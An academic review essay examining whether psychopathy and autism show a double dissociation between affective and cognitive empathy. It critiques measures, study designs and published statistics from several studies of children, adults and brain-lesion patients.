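# Cognitive and affective empathy in psychopathy and autism

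## The parts of empathy, the two conditions and how they are measured

Empathy is a general name for how people understand, share and respond to what others think and feel. Psychologists have not agreed on a definition, and *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (Utanğaç and Lander, 2026) cites a review that counted 43. Most researchers now treat empathy as several capacities instead of one. Psychopathy and autism matter to that view because both have a reputation for a lack of empathy, but what is lacking seems to differ between them.

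Perspective-taking is working out what another person thinks, wants or feels, without having to feel it. Researchers also call it cognitive empathy, theory of mind or mentalising. For example, suppose a woman loses her job on the afternoon before dinner with an old friend and decides not to mention it. She smiles and says work is fine, but the friend notices that the smile came late, remembers talk of redundancies at the woman's firm, and concludes that she has had bad news and would rather not discuss it.

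The friend may start to feel gloomy too. Emotion sharing, also called affective empathy or affective resonance, means coming to feel something like what another person feels because that person feels it. *Neural responses to others' pain vary with psychopathic traits* (Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues, 2015) defines affective resonance as a state brought on by observing or imagining another person's state. A friend who was already gloomy on arrival and simply stays that way is therefore not sharing the other person's emotion.

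Concern means caring about another's welfare and feeling moved to help, whether or not one shares the feeling. A friend who remains cheerful but lingers over coffee in case someone who is upset wants to talk shows concern. A friend who finds the evening unbearable and goes home early shows personal distress, which is upset at another's suffering that centres on one's own discomfort. *Empathic disequilibrium in two different measures of empathy predicts autism traits* treats both as emotional responses to someone's distress and classes them as "emotional empathy". The shared label obscures a large difference, since concern can lead a person to stay and help while personal distress can lead them to leave.

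The parts can occur separately. A swindler at the same table might read the late smile just as well and see someone easy to cheat. A toddler might come to share the low mood without knowing what a job is.

"Affective theory of mind" means knowing what someone feels, for instance that a woman is ashamed. "Cognitive theory of mind" means knowing what someone believes or intends, for instance that the woman thinks her secret is safe. Both are forms of perspective-taking. Affective theory of mind is regularly confused with feeling what another person feels, a mistake that Gillespie, Mitchell and Abu-Akel (2017) explicitly warn against in *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies*. Researchers also define "empathy" differently. Stietz, Jauk and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking*, use it only for emotion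 sharing, whereas Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, use it to cover perspective-taking, sharing and concern.

A further distinction, between ability and propensity, applies to all of these. The friend may be able to read the smile but not bother to. Keysers and Gazzola, in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, separate what people can do when asked to empathise from what they do unprompted, and argue that the difference is crucial for describing both psychopathy and autism. Batchelder, Brosnan and Ashwin (2017), in *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*, make much the same distinction between ability and "drive".

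### The standard claim

On the standard account, people with psychopathy have no trouble working out what others think and feel but are unmoved by others' feelings, while autistic people have trouble working out what others think and feel but respond emotionally once they know.

The claim in this form goes back to a review by the psychologist James Blair, *Responding to the emotions of others* (2005). He argued that empathy is a loose collection of partly separate brain systems and that the problems found in the two conditions "doubly dissociate". In a double dissociation, one group does badly on task A but not on task B, and another group does the reverse. This pattern is stronger evidence of separate systems than a single group's failure. If autistic people failed A and passed B, A might just be the harder task, but if people with psychopathy also passed A and failed B, difficulty alone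 could not explain both results. Blair made the comparison again in 2008, separating theory of mind from emotional empathy.

Blair's original version was more guarded than the summary that later papers repeat. It divided empathy into cognitive empathy, emotional empathy and "motor empathy", the automatic copying of other people's expressions and postures. Blair wrote that it was unclear whether emotional empathy is impaired at all in autism and that the evidence of impairment was weak, but this does not show that emotional empathy is intact. Blair also defined emotional empathy fairly narrowly, chiefly as a reaction to faces, voices and body movements, with a second form for reactions to news such as "Adam just lost his house". The scheme did not include concern as a separate part. Blair drew the contrast between psychopathy and autism by comparing separate bodies of research on each condition.

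### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. No psychiatric body recognises a diagnosis of that name. The nearest official diagnoses are conduct disorder in young people and antisocial personality disorder in adults, both based largely on behaviour. Blair estimated that perhaps a quarter of people with these diagnoses have psychopathy.

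Studies of offenders mostly measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional file and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Eighteen of the items fall under two factors, each with two facets. Factor 1 combines an interpersonal facet (grandiosity, glibness, deception, manipulation) with an affective facet, which *Psychopathic Traits in Adult versus Adolescent Males* describes as lack of remorse, lack of empathy, shallow affect and failure to accept responsibility. Factor 2 combines a lifestyle facet (impulsive, irresponsible, sensation-seeking behaviour) with an antisocial facet (misconduct that starts early and takes many forms). The other two items, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short marriages, count only towards the total.

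By convention, researchers call a score of 30 or more high psychopathy. Radecki and colleagues cite a prevalence of about 1.2 per cent among adults in general and up to 25 per cent among prisoners. In their own sample of 804 imprisoned American men, 178 scored 30 or more and 289 scored 20 or less. They left the 337 in between out of the comparison of high and low scorers. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* describes psychopathy as a matter of degree, so the threshold marks no natural boundary. It also notes that some researchers lower the threshold to 25 when raters have only the file. Raters can also disagree. *Predicting Institutional Violence* reports agreement between raters in everyday prison and court use ranging from .45, which is poor, to .92, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

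Lack of empathy is one of the things raters score on the checklist, so some link between a high total and low empathy exists by definition. It is more informative to ask which part of empathy is low.

Outside prisons, researchers generally use self-report scales because psychopathic traits vary across the whole population. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy scale gives one score for callous and manipulative "primary" traits and another for impulsive "secondary" traits. The Psychopathic Personality Traits Scale–Revised, which Utanğaç and Lander used, leaves out criminal behaviour in order to measure personality separately from criminal history. But two of its four subscales cover how far respondents share others' feelings and how well they understand them, so any correlation with an empathy questionnaire partly reflects this overlap in content. All these scales also rely on respondents to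 report their own deceitfulness honestly.

Children and adolescents with what researchers call callous-unemotional traits lack guilt and concern for others and show little emotion. Researchers treat these traits as the childhood counterpart of the core emotional features of psychopathy and usually measure them with questionnaires completed by parents, teachers or the young people themselves. The Psychopathy Checklist also has a youth version, which likewise has 20 items and relies on an interview and records.

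### Autism

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition that clinicians diagnose from difficulties in social interaction and communication, together with restricted, repetitive patterns of behaviour, that go back to early childhood. The criteria include trouble with social and emotional give-and-take, but not lack of empathy as such. Many older studies recruited people with Asperger syndrome, a label for autistic people without delayed language or intellectual disability. The American diagnostic manual merged this label into autism spectrum disorder in 2013.

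Researchers also study autism as a trait, which the Autism-Spectrum Quotient measures with 50 self-report statements. One statement concerns difficulty in working out other people's intentions, so this scale too overlaps slightly with the empathy that researchers want to compare it with. Its developers suggested 32 out of 50 as a threshold for clinically significant traits. Gillespie and colleagues tested 55 healthy adults, whose average score was about 14 and whose highest was 29. In a sample like that, "high autistic traits" means high for people without a diagnosis, and a finding about them may not hold for autistic people.

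### The tests of empathy

The classic test of perspective-taking is the false-belief story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. The test also requires language and memory, and it is too easy for most adults. *A narrative sequencing and mentalizing training for adults with autism* notes that some autistic adults pass certain false-belief tasks, so passing doesn't rule out trouble in quicker and messier situations. Researchers have written harder stories and filmed silent scenes that involve misunderstanding, deception and double bluff. In *Mentalizing difficulties are transdiagnostic*, children explained why a character acted as they did, and scored two points for an accurate account of the character's mental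 state and one for a partial account.

The moving-triangles animations also test perspective-taking, but without a story. Two triangles move about a screen, and in one clip the small triangle seems to be persuading the big one to move away from an exit. Viewers describe what they saw, and raters score how far each description uses the language of intention, from 0 to 5, and how well it fits the clip, from 0 to 2. A person can score low by being terse or by choosing not to talk about triangles as if they had plans, so the scores reflect propensity as well as ability. *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* examines a version that reduces the verbal load by having viewers classify each clip as no interaction, physical interaction or mental interaction.

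Reading the Mind in the Eyes is the most popular of these tests and perhaps the least well founded. Participants see 36 black-and-white photographs of the eye region, each with four words, and pick the word that best fits what the person is thinking or feeling, such as "distrustful". Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, explain that the photographs came from magazines and that the test's creators supplied the words. The creators kept an item if at least half of a British convenience sample of 225 people chose the intended word and no more than a quarter agreed on any one wrong word, so the correct answer is the majority view of that sample. In one study in China, over 60 per cent of participants preferred a "wrong" word to the official one, and the researchers changed the scoring key.

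Higgins and colleagues also analysed nine large datasets and found that the items did not behave like measures of a single ability in any of them, although a total score assumes that they do. Scores probably also partly reflect vocabulary. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports that they relate strongly to word knowledge, and that the test may measure emotion recognition more than wider reasoning about minds. The paper still uses the test because ordinary adults rarely get everything right, so their scores vary.

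Researchers also measure empathy with questionnaires. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index has four subscales of seven statements each, and respondents mark how well each statement describes them. One perspective-taking statement is about finding it hard to see things from the "other guy's" point of view. A typical empathic-concern statement is about having tender feelings for people less fortunate than oneself. A typical personal-distress statement is about feeling ill at ease in emergencies. The fourth subscale, fantasy, covers absorption in fictional characters, and its relevance to empathy is doubtful.

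None of the four subscales directly measures emotion sharing. Researchers have long reported the empathic-concern score as "affective empathy", a practice that Radecki and colleagues reject because it conflates sharing with concern. Papers that report reduced affective empathy on this index have usually found reduced concern. The Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy comes closer to measuring sharing, with statements such as "People I am with have a strong influence on my mood".

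People filling in self-report questionnaires may want to look kind, and Batchelder and colleagues point out that phrases like "I try to" capture propensity more than ability. Harrison, Brownlow and colleagues (2022), in *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Nonautistic Adults*, reviewed 19 empathy questionnaires and could not recommend any in its current form. They concluded that without tests of whether autistic and non-autistic adults interpret the statements the same way, researchers can't tell how much of a difference in scores reflects a difference in empathy.

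The Multifaceted Empathy Test combines a performance measure with a self-rating. Participants see 40 photographs of people in emotional situations, such as someone terrified or victorious. They first choose the right word for the person's state from four options, which tests affective perspective-taking. Then they rate their own response. This rating differs between versions of the test, so two studies that both report "emotional empathy" may have measured different things. Dziobek, Rogers and colleagues (2007) introduced the test in *Dissociation of Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Adults with Asperger Syndrome* and defined its emotional side as empathic concern. In keeping with this definition, participants in *Persisting Effects of Ayahuasca on Empathy, Creative Thinking, Decentering, Personality, and Well-Being* rated how concerned they felt for the person in the picture, and they also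 rated how aroused they felt. In *Peripheral oxytocin is inversely correlated with cognitive, but not emotional empathy*, participants rated how strongly they felt "the same emotion", which is a measure of sharing. Utanğaç and Lander had people rate how far they "empathized" and let them decide what the word meant.

A simpler method is meant to measure only emotion sharing. Participants see a sad, fearful, angry or happy face and rate how it makes them feel, from very bad to very good. Researchers take a drop in mood in response to a sad face as a sign of sharing. But someone may fail to show the drop because they misread the face or because they have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Unpleasant feelings in response to a fearful face could equally be personal distress.

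### Effect sizes

Cohen's *d*, one of three statistics that recur in this literature, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of scores within the groups. In Radecki and colleagues' sample, the men high in psychopathy had an average IQ of 100.03 and the men low in it 98.56, with a standard deviation of about 13 in each group. Dividing the difference of 1.47 points by 13 gives *d* = 0.11. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average man in the high-psychopathy group outscores about 54 per cent of the low group. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.8, the average man in the higher-scoring group would outscore 79 per cent of the other group. The design of a study also affects *d*. Comparing the top of a scale with the bottom, and dropping the middle, tends to give a larger value than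 splitting everybody into two halves.

Hedges' *g* is *d* corrected downward for small samples. It is about 4 per cent lower than *d* with ten people in each group and practically equal to it with hundreds.

The correlation *r* describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of variation that the two have in common, so an *r* of 0.1 means 1 per cent. Utanğaç and Lander cite a meta-analysis in which people's own reports of their cognitive empathy explained only 1 per cent of the variation in their performance on tests of it. A questionnaire score for perspective-taking is therefore very poor evidence of how well someone reads other people.

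## Studies that test both conditions on the same tasks

Blair compared separate bodies of research, so apparent differences between the groups could be due to differences between the tests. If researchers gave offenders an easy test of perspective-taking and autistic children a hard one, the offenders would look unimpaired and the children impaired, even if both were equally good at it. In a fairer comparison, both groups and a control group would do the same tasks. Only a few studies have done this, and most of their participants have been schoolboys or students.

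### What a double dissociation needs

Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the term to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who used it in 1955 for brain injuries in which damage to one part of the brain makes it hard to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, and damage to another part does the reverse.

In a study of groups, the pattern involves four averages, two groups on two tasks, and the claim is that the gap between the groups changes from one task to the other. Statisticians call this a group-by-task interaction, and it must be tested directly, because two gaps can be similar even if one is statistically significant and the other isn't. By convention, a gap is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time (p < .05). Suppose people with psychopathy score below controls by *d* = 0.6 on emotion sharing (p = .04)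 and by *d* = 0.5 on perspective-taking (p = .09). Researchers might well call emotion sharing impaired and perspective-taking intact, even though the two gaps are almost the same size.

The tasks also have to be hard enough, and about equally hard. When nearly everyone gets full marks, a test is at ceiling and can hide a real difference between groups. When one task is harder than the other, a group that is slightly worse at everything, perhaps because of lower IQ, may lose marks only on the harder task and so appear to have a specific deficit.

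Even a clean double dissociation doesn't prove that the mind has separate systems for the two tasks. Davies treats the reasoning as an inference to the best available explanation, which a better one can displace, whereas Teuber spoke of conclusive proof. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), offers a counterexample from digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. Nobody concludes that people digest the two foods with separate systems. The processes share almost everything and differ in some small step, and the same could be true of perspective-taking and emotion sharing. Chater adds that a person may have a backup for one task and not for another. For example, someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Similarly, an autistic adult who has worked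 out a rule for false-belief stories might pass them but still have trouble following a conversation.

Using group averages also requires assuming that each group is uniform in the respects that matter. Davies reports an argument by the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza that averaging across patients makes sense only if they all have the same damage in those respects. Neither autism nor psychopathy is nearly that uniform.

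Teuber's reasoning also concerned brains that had developed normally before injury, whereas autism, and probably psychopathy, begins in childhood. Karmiloff-Smith (2002) argues in *The Clue Is in the Genes . . . Or Is It?* that the specialised parts of an adult brain may be a product of development, so one cannot assume that infants start out with them. McClelland and Lupyan (2003) go further in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, arguing that different developmental problems can produce opposite deficits in one integrated system. The philosopher Edouard Machery disagrees with Karmiloff-Smith in *Developmental Disorders and Cognitive Architecture* and defends the use of developmental disorders as evidence about the mind's components.

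That dispute is about the stronger conclusion, that cognitive and affective empathy rely on separate systems. The crossover in the scores would be enough to support the weaker conclusion, that a person can have trouble with one part of empathy and not with another, but even the crossover is hard to show.

### A model case from brain injury

The empathy study that comes closest to Teuber's pattern, *Two systems for empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, 2009), tested people with localised brain damage rather than people with psychopathy or autism. It compared 30 patients with 34 healthy people. Eleven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, a fold on the outer side of the frontal lobe. The other eleven had damage outside the frontal lobes and served as a second control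 group.

All participants completed the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, chose between two words for the emotion in each of 52 photographs of eyes, and answered questions about eight stories in which one person has a false idea of what another believes. The researchers combined the results into a cognitive index and an emotional index. The cognitive index included the questionnaire's perspective-taking and fantasy subscales and the stories, while the emotional index included the empathic concern and personal distress subscales and the photographs.

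Patients with ventromedial damage scored lower on the cognitive index, and patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus scored lower on the emotional one. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues tested the interaction between group and index directly and found it significant (p = .001). It remained significant when they adjusted in turn for age, education, lesion size, depression and verbal ability. The study is a useful model for comparisons of psychopathy and autism because it includes both the opposite deficits and a direct test of the interaction.

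The emotional index is less satisfactory. It combines concern with personal distress, neither of which is emotion sharing. It also includes matching a word to a pair of eyes, which is a test of perspective-taking. Concern scores were almost unrelated to performance on the photographs (*r* = 0.02), so there is little reason to think that the index measures a single ability.

The pattern also held for only some of the patients. Five of the eleven with ventromedial damage scored at least one standard deviation below average on the cognitive index, as did one patient with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus. On the emotional index, four of the eight with inferior frontal damage scored that low, as did one ventromedial patient. Two-thirds of the patients had head injuries, which can cause more widespread damage than a scan reveals. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues thought that both kinds of damage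 might lower both kinds of empathy somewhat, and that the two systems might overlap. A later review by Schneider and Koenigs (2017) is consistent with this. It links ventromedial damage to blunted emotion, weaker bodily arousal, and problems with emotion recognition, empathy and moral judgement.

### Comparisons of boys

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, were the first to directly compare boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys on a range of empathy tasks. They tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16 from English schools, in four groups. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, which the study defined as high teacher ratings for both conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits. Twenty-three had conduct problems without the callous-unemotional traits, which let the researchers check whether low empathy goes with conduct problems alone. Twenty-one were autistic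 boys from special units, and 31 were comparison boys from mainstream schools.

Two of the tasks dealt with feelings. In one, the boys imagined hurting another boy, either in retaliation or to get something they wanted, and rated how much they would care about the results, including the victim feeling bad. In the other, they rated what they would feel in situations that call for fear, guilt, disgust or embarrassment, such as having made a quiet girl cry. Both tasks stated the other person's feelings wherever they mattered, so the boys didn't need to work them out.

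The other two tasks tested perspective-taking. The boys answered questions about a false-belief story in which a boy hides chocolate from a girl without knowing that she is watching through the window, and they described four of the moving-triangles animations.

When the stories involved hurting someone for gain, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than comparison boys about the victim's feelings (p = .02) and more about being "boss". They also said they would feel less bad than autistic boys about what they had done (p = .02). Autistic boys did not differ significantly from comparison boys on either feelings task. Boys with conduct problems but no callous traits did not differ significantly from comparison boys on anything. The table gives group averages for IQ and the remaining measures.

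| Measure | Psychopathic tendencies | Autistic | Conduct problems only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own fear (1 to 4) | 2.28 | 3.09 | 2.54 | 2.90 |
| Own guilt (1 to 4) | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| False-belief story (out of 14) | 14.00 | 13.2 | 13.65 | 13.93 |
| Animations: language of intention (out of 20) | 12.26 | 11.19 | 13.16 | 13.75 |
| Animations: fit with the clip (out of 8) | 3.95 | 3.93 | 4.26 | 4.42 |
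| IQ | 87.00 | 94.33 | 91.26 | 99.81 |

Autistic boys scored significantly lower than comparison boys on the false-belief story and on the language of intention, but boys with psychopathic tendencies did not score significantly lower on either. Jones and colleagues concluded that psychopathic tendencies are associated with difficulty resonating with other people's distress, and autism with difficulty knowing what other people think.

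The false-belief story is weak evidence because it was too easy. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies who took it got full marks, and the autistic boys lost less than a point on average, a ceiling effect that Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the crossover depends on this test, since it was the only perspective-taking measure on which boys with psychopathic tendencies did significantly better than autistic boys.

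The animations were harder, and their results are much less clear. Jones and colleagues don't report effect sizes, so I calculated them from the published means and standard deviations. On the language of intention, autistic boys scored lower than comparison boys by *d* = 1.02. Boys with psychopathic tendencies scored lower than comparison boys by *d* = 0.62, which is more than a medium-sized gap. In an ordinary two-group test, that gap would be close to the threshold for significance, with p about .03 if all the boys completed the animations and about .05 if, as the published statistics imply, only 81 of the 96 did. It wasn't significant in the study because Jones and colleagues rightly corrected for comparing four groups with one another. The gap between the autistic boys and the boys with psychopathic tendencies was *d* = 0.38 and also not significant.

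Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear than comparison boys (*d* = 0.79). Jones and colleagues treated this as a deficit, but not the difference of *d* = 0.62 on the animations. They analysed each task separately and never tested whether the gap between the groups differed from one task to another.

Boys with psychopathic tendencies averaged almost 13 IQ points less than comparison boys, so their lower scores on the animations may have little to do with perspective-taking. That possibility would partly support the standard claim. Jones and colleagues report that the significant differences between groups remained after adjusting for age and IQ.

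None of the tasks measured emotion sharing. A boy's own fear isn't empathy, and caring whether a victim feels bad is closer to concern. The finding on caring is also a little circular, because boys whose teachers rated them as uncaring said they would care less. The autistic group was not screened for callous traits. Their average on the teachers' scale was 26.8, with a wide spread, and the threshold for the psychopathic group was 32. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten of the autistic boys would have passed that threshold. Excluding them might have made the difference in caring between the groups larger.

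The study is good evidence that boys with psychopathic tendencies say they care less than comparison boys do about people they hurt, but weak evidence that they work out what other people are thinking normally.

Schwenck, Mergenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *Empathy in children with autism and conduct disorder*, ran a larger comparison with boys from psychiatric services: 55 autistic boys, 36 with conduct disorder and high callous-unemotional traits, 34 with conduct disorder and low callous-unemotional traits, and 67 controls. The tasks covered recognising emotions, taking another person's perspective, and responding emotionally to people's situations in films. The film task is closer to a measure of emotion sharing than any task Jones and colleagues used. Autistic boys had trouble with cognitive empathy, and boys with conduct disorder and high callous-unemotional traits were less moved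 by the films. Boys with conduct disorder and low callous-unemotional traits did not differ from controls, although they reacted less to the films than autistic boys did. All the groups improved with age.

This is probably the strongest behavioural support for the contrast in children, since the participants had clinical diagnoses and the groups were larger. However, the analysis tested for an interaction between group and age, not between group and task. It therefore shows that the groups differ in empathy, but not whether the difference is reliably larger on one type of task than on another.

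Other studies of children and adolescents fit this pattern less well. Maguire, Warman and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, reviewed 36 studies that looked at both conditions or at traits of both. Georgiou and colleagues found that callous traits were associated with both poorer perspective-taking and weaker emotional responses in 163 children aged 3 to 8. Pasalich and colleagues found the same in 134 children aged 3 to 9 with conduct problems. Both studies used a questionnaire whose emotional scale may not measure what it should. Vilas and colleagues compared autistic adolescents with adolescents who had behavioural difficulties and higher callous traits. Both groups did worse than controls on perspective-taking but did not differ from them on affective empathy. Maguire and colleagues suggest that age may explain some of the disagreement, because there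 is some evidence that boys with psychopathic traits outgrow their difficulty with perspective-taking around puberty.

### Traits in the general population

Researchers can also measure psychopathic and autistic traits in people with no diagnosis. Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting empathy*, did this with 110 healthy adults aged 18 to 33 to see how each set of traits related to perspective-taking and emotion sharing. Participants described four of the triangle animations to test perspective-taking, and rated their own feelings in response to emotional faces to test emotion sharing. They also completed questionnaires on psychopathic traits, autistic traits and alexithymia.

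Psychopathic traits correlated with weaker emotion sharing (*r* = −0.258, p = .007) but not significantly with perspective-taking (*r* = −0.046). Autistic traits correlated with poorer perspective-taking (*r* = −0.209, p = .028) but not significantly with emotion sharing (*r* = −0.102). This pattern appears to match the standard claim, and people often cite it as support.

But again two of these correlations are significant and two are not, and that doesn't show that they differ from each other. Williams's test compares two correlations that come from the same people and share a variable. Lockwood and colleagues don't report it, but the correlations they print are all it needs. Call the two correlations of interest r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the two sets of traits r₃, and the number of people N. Then

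t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[ (N − 1)(1 + r₃) ÷ ( 2D(N − 1)/(N − 3) + m²(1 − r₃)³ ) ]

where m is the average of r₁ and r₂, and D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₃² + 2r₁r₂r₃. For emotion sharing, r₁ is −0.258, r₂ is −0.102 and r₃ is 0.244. This makes D equal to 0.876 and the square root equal to 8.68. Multiplying 8.68 by the difference of −0.156 gives t = −1.35, with 107 degrees of freedom and p of about .18. For perspective-taking the difference between −0.209 and −0.046 gives t = −1.40 and p of about .16. Neither contrast is significant. On these data nobody can say with confidence that psychopathic traits are worse for emotion sharing than autistic traits are, or that autistic traits are worse for perspective-taking.

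There is a fairer test, however, because a double dissociation is a claim about all four correlations at once. Put every score on the same scale, and for each person subtract autistic traits from psychopathic traits, and perspective-taking from emotion sharing. If the standard claim is right, people whose psychopathic traits outweigh their autistic traits should do relatively worse on emotion sharing than on perspective-taking. The published correlations are enough for this too. The two differences correlate at

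(−0.258 + 0.046 + 0.102 − 0.209) ÷ √[ (2 − 2 × 0.244)(2 − 2 × 0.399) ] = −0.24

which is significant (t = −2.53 with 108 degrees of freedom, p of about .013). So the interaction is there, and it is better evidence for the contrast than the pattern of significant and non-significant results that Lockwood and colleagues rely on. It is also small, amounting to about 6 per cent of the variation, and a calculation that someone thinks up after seeing the results deserves less trust than one planned in advance.

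Most of that interaction comes from psychopathy. By Williams's test, psychopathic traits were more closely tied to weak emotion sharing than to weak perspective-taking (t = −2.07, p ≈ .04). For autistic traits, the corresponding difference was not significant (t = −1.03, p ≈ .30). When Lockwood and colleagues controlled for alexithymia and psychopathic traits, the link between autistic traits and perspective-taking narrowly missed significance (p = .065), although its size hardly changed. Alexithymia was independently associated with weaker emotion sharing.

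Maguire and colleagues describe a similar study of 90 adults by Oliver and colleagues. Psychopathic traits were associated with less concern and less emotion sharing, but not with accuracy in perspective-taking. Autistic traits were not associated with any of the three, but scores on the perspective-taking test were near the maximum. The results again supported the psychopathy half of the contrast but not the autism half, this time possibly because the test was too easy. Lockwood and colleagues' participants were also healthy adults with an average IQ of 117, and probably few of them were very autistic or very psychopathic.

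A bigger problem for the standard claim is that it may link psychopathy to the wrong component of empathy. In *Feeling, Caring, Knowing Revisited*, Brazil, Kurganov and colleagues (2024) gave 884 college students questionnaires that measured emotion sharing, perspective-taking and concern separately. When all three were analyzed together, psychopathic traits were associated with less concern and autistic traits with less perspective-taking. Emotion sharing was not independently linked to either. Brazil and colleagues suggest that neither condition may involve a core problem with sharing feelings.

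That result would fit well with Jones and colleagues' findings, since the boys with psychopathic tendencies mainly lacked care for the victim. It is harder to reconcile with the findings of Lockwood and colleagues, whose participants reacted to faces instead of describing themselves. Brazil and colleagues' study relies entirely on self-report, and a student who admits to being callous on one questionnaire is likely to admit to little concern on the next. People who readily share others' feelings also tend to feel concern for them, so holding concern constant may remove part of the relationship between emotion sharing and psychopathy. Still, studies that divide empathy into only two parts can't distinguish the role of concern from that of sharing, because they combine both under "affective empathy".

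### Brain responses in both conditions

*Neural mechanisms of social-emotional dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder and conduct disorder* (Klapwijk, 2018) describes a brain-scanning study, first published by Klapwijk and colleagues in 2016, that compared 23 autistic boys, 23 boys with conduct disorder and high callous-unemotional traits, and 33 controls. They were 15 to 19 years old, and the boys with conduct disorder came from a juvenile detention centre and a forensic psychiatric unit. In the scanner, all participants looked at angry and fearful faces. In some blocks they named the emotion in the face, in others they named their own emotional response to it, and in a control task they judged how wide the face was.

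Autistic boys showed a weaker response than callous boys in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they named the other person's emotion. When the boys reported their own reaction, callous boys showed a weaker response than controls in the inferior frontal gyrus and the nearby anterior insula. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues' lesion study involved roughly the same two frontal regions, and the group differences here fit the standard claim that autism impairs cognitive empathy and psychopathy impairs affective empathy.

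Klapwijk expected only callous boys to show a weak response in the amygdala, a deep brain structure important for emotional reactions. But both callous and autistic boys showed one when they reported their own reactions. When the researchers adjusted for IQ, which was highest in the autistic group, only the autistic boys differed from controls in the amygdala. The inferior frontal result is also less specific than it looks. A whole-brain search for areas where autistic boys responded more than callous boys didn't find that region. The two groups differed there only in a follow-up test of the region, which the researchers had already selected because callous boys and controls differed in it.

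The boys' behaviour showed little sign of the dissociation. The three groups recognised emotions about equally well. On a questionnaire, callous boys rated their affective empathy far lower than the others did (25.0, against 36.2 for autistic boys and 36.5 for controls), but the autistic and callous boys rated their cognitive empathy almost identically (34.4 and 34.3). The only evidence for a cognitive deficit in the autistic boys is therefore their ventromedial response, and Klapwijk points out that this region has many functions, including regulating emotion. Klapwijk also cites Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues to support linking the inferior frontal gyrus with affective empathy, so the agreement between the two studies is less independent than it first appears. Chater's point about allergies also applies to brain scans, since two tasks can activate different regions and still share most of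 their underlying mechanisms.

Adults with severe psychopathy and autistic adults rarely appear in the same study. Only three of the 36 studies in Maguire and colleagues' review used the PCL-R, and only two of those compared offenders high in psychopathy with diagnosed autistic adults. Each included 19 offenders, 20 autistic men and 19 controls, and examined the men's brains rather than testing their empathy. In Sun and colleagues' study, brain areas for movement and bodily sensation responded more weakly to emotional faces and voices in both groups than in controls, and the offenders showed this weaker response to more of the emotions. This looks like a difference of degree and does not support the idea that the two conditions are opposites.

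### People with both sets of traits

Among children without a diagnosis, autistic and callous-unemotional traits correlate positively, at 0.40 to 0.60, in the studies reviewed by Maguire and colleagues. This is evidence against the view that psychopathy and autism are mirror images, because few people would then have both. The larger correlations come from studies that deliberately recruited children with high or low empathy, which probably inflated them. In adults the correlations are weaker (0.19 in one sample of 723 people) or absent.

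Rogers, Viding and colleagues (2006), in *Autism spectrum disorder and psychopathy*, studied 28 autistic boys chosen for their difficult and aggressive behaviour. The boys' psychopathic tendencies were unrelated to the severity of their autism or to how well they read other minds. According to Maguire and colleagues' summary, the boys with high callous traits were worse than the others at recognising sadness and at telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Rogers and colleagues called this a "double hit", meaning that a small number of autistic people have an additional impairment in responding to distress that isn't part of autism itself. A twin study in the same review found that most of the genetic influence on psychopathic tendencies was separate from the influence on autistic traits, which lends some support to this idea.

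People with a double hit would also help in drawing conclusions from the whole comparison. Kadlec and van Rooij, building on work by Dunn and Kirsner, describe a pattern stronger than the ordinary double dissociation, which they call a reversed association, and explain that it is enough to infer at least two underlying processes. In a reversed association, scores on two tasks move together across some groups and in opposite directions across others. A group low on both perspective-taking and emotional response, compared with controls high on both, would show the scores moving together. Groups with autism alone and psychopathy alone would show them moving in opposite directions, provided that each really had the profile that the standard claim gives it.

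Evidence on people with both callous and autistic traits is limited and conflicting. Pasalich and colleagues found that children with high levels of both tended to have the lowest affective empathy, as would be expected if the effects of the two add up. *Callous unemotional traits, autism spectrum disorder symptoms and empathy in boys* (Pijper, de Wied and colleagues, 2016) found nearly the opposite in 49 boys aged 7 to 12 with serious behaviour problems. Among boys with few autistic symptoms, those with more callous traits reported feeling much less sad when others were sad (a standardised slope of −0.70). The link was about half as strong at average levels of autistic symptoms (−0.34), and there was almost no link among boys with many autistic symptoms (0.03). On a broader scale of affective empathy, callous traits were not significantly related to scores at any level of autistic symptoms.

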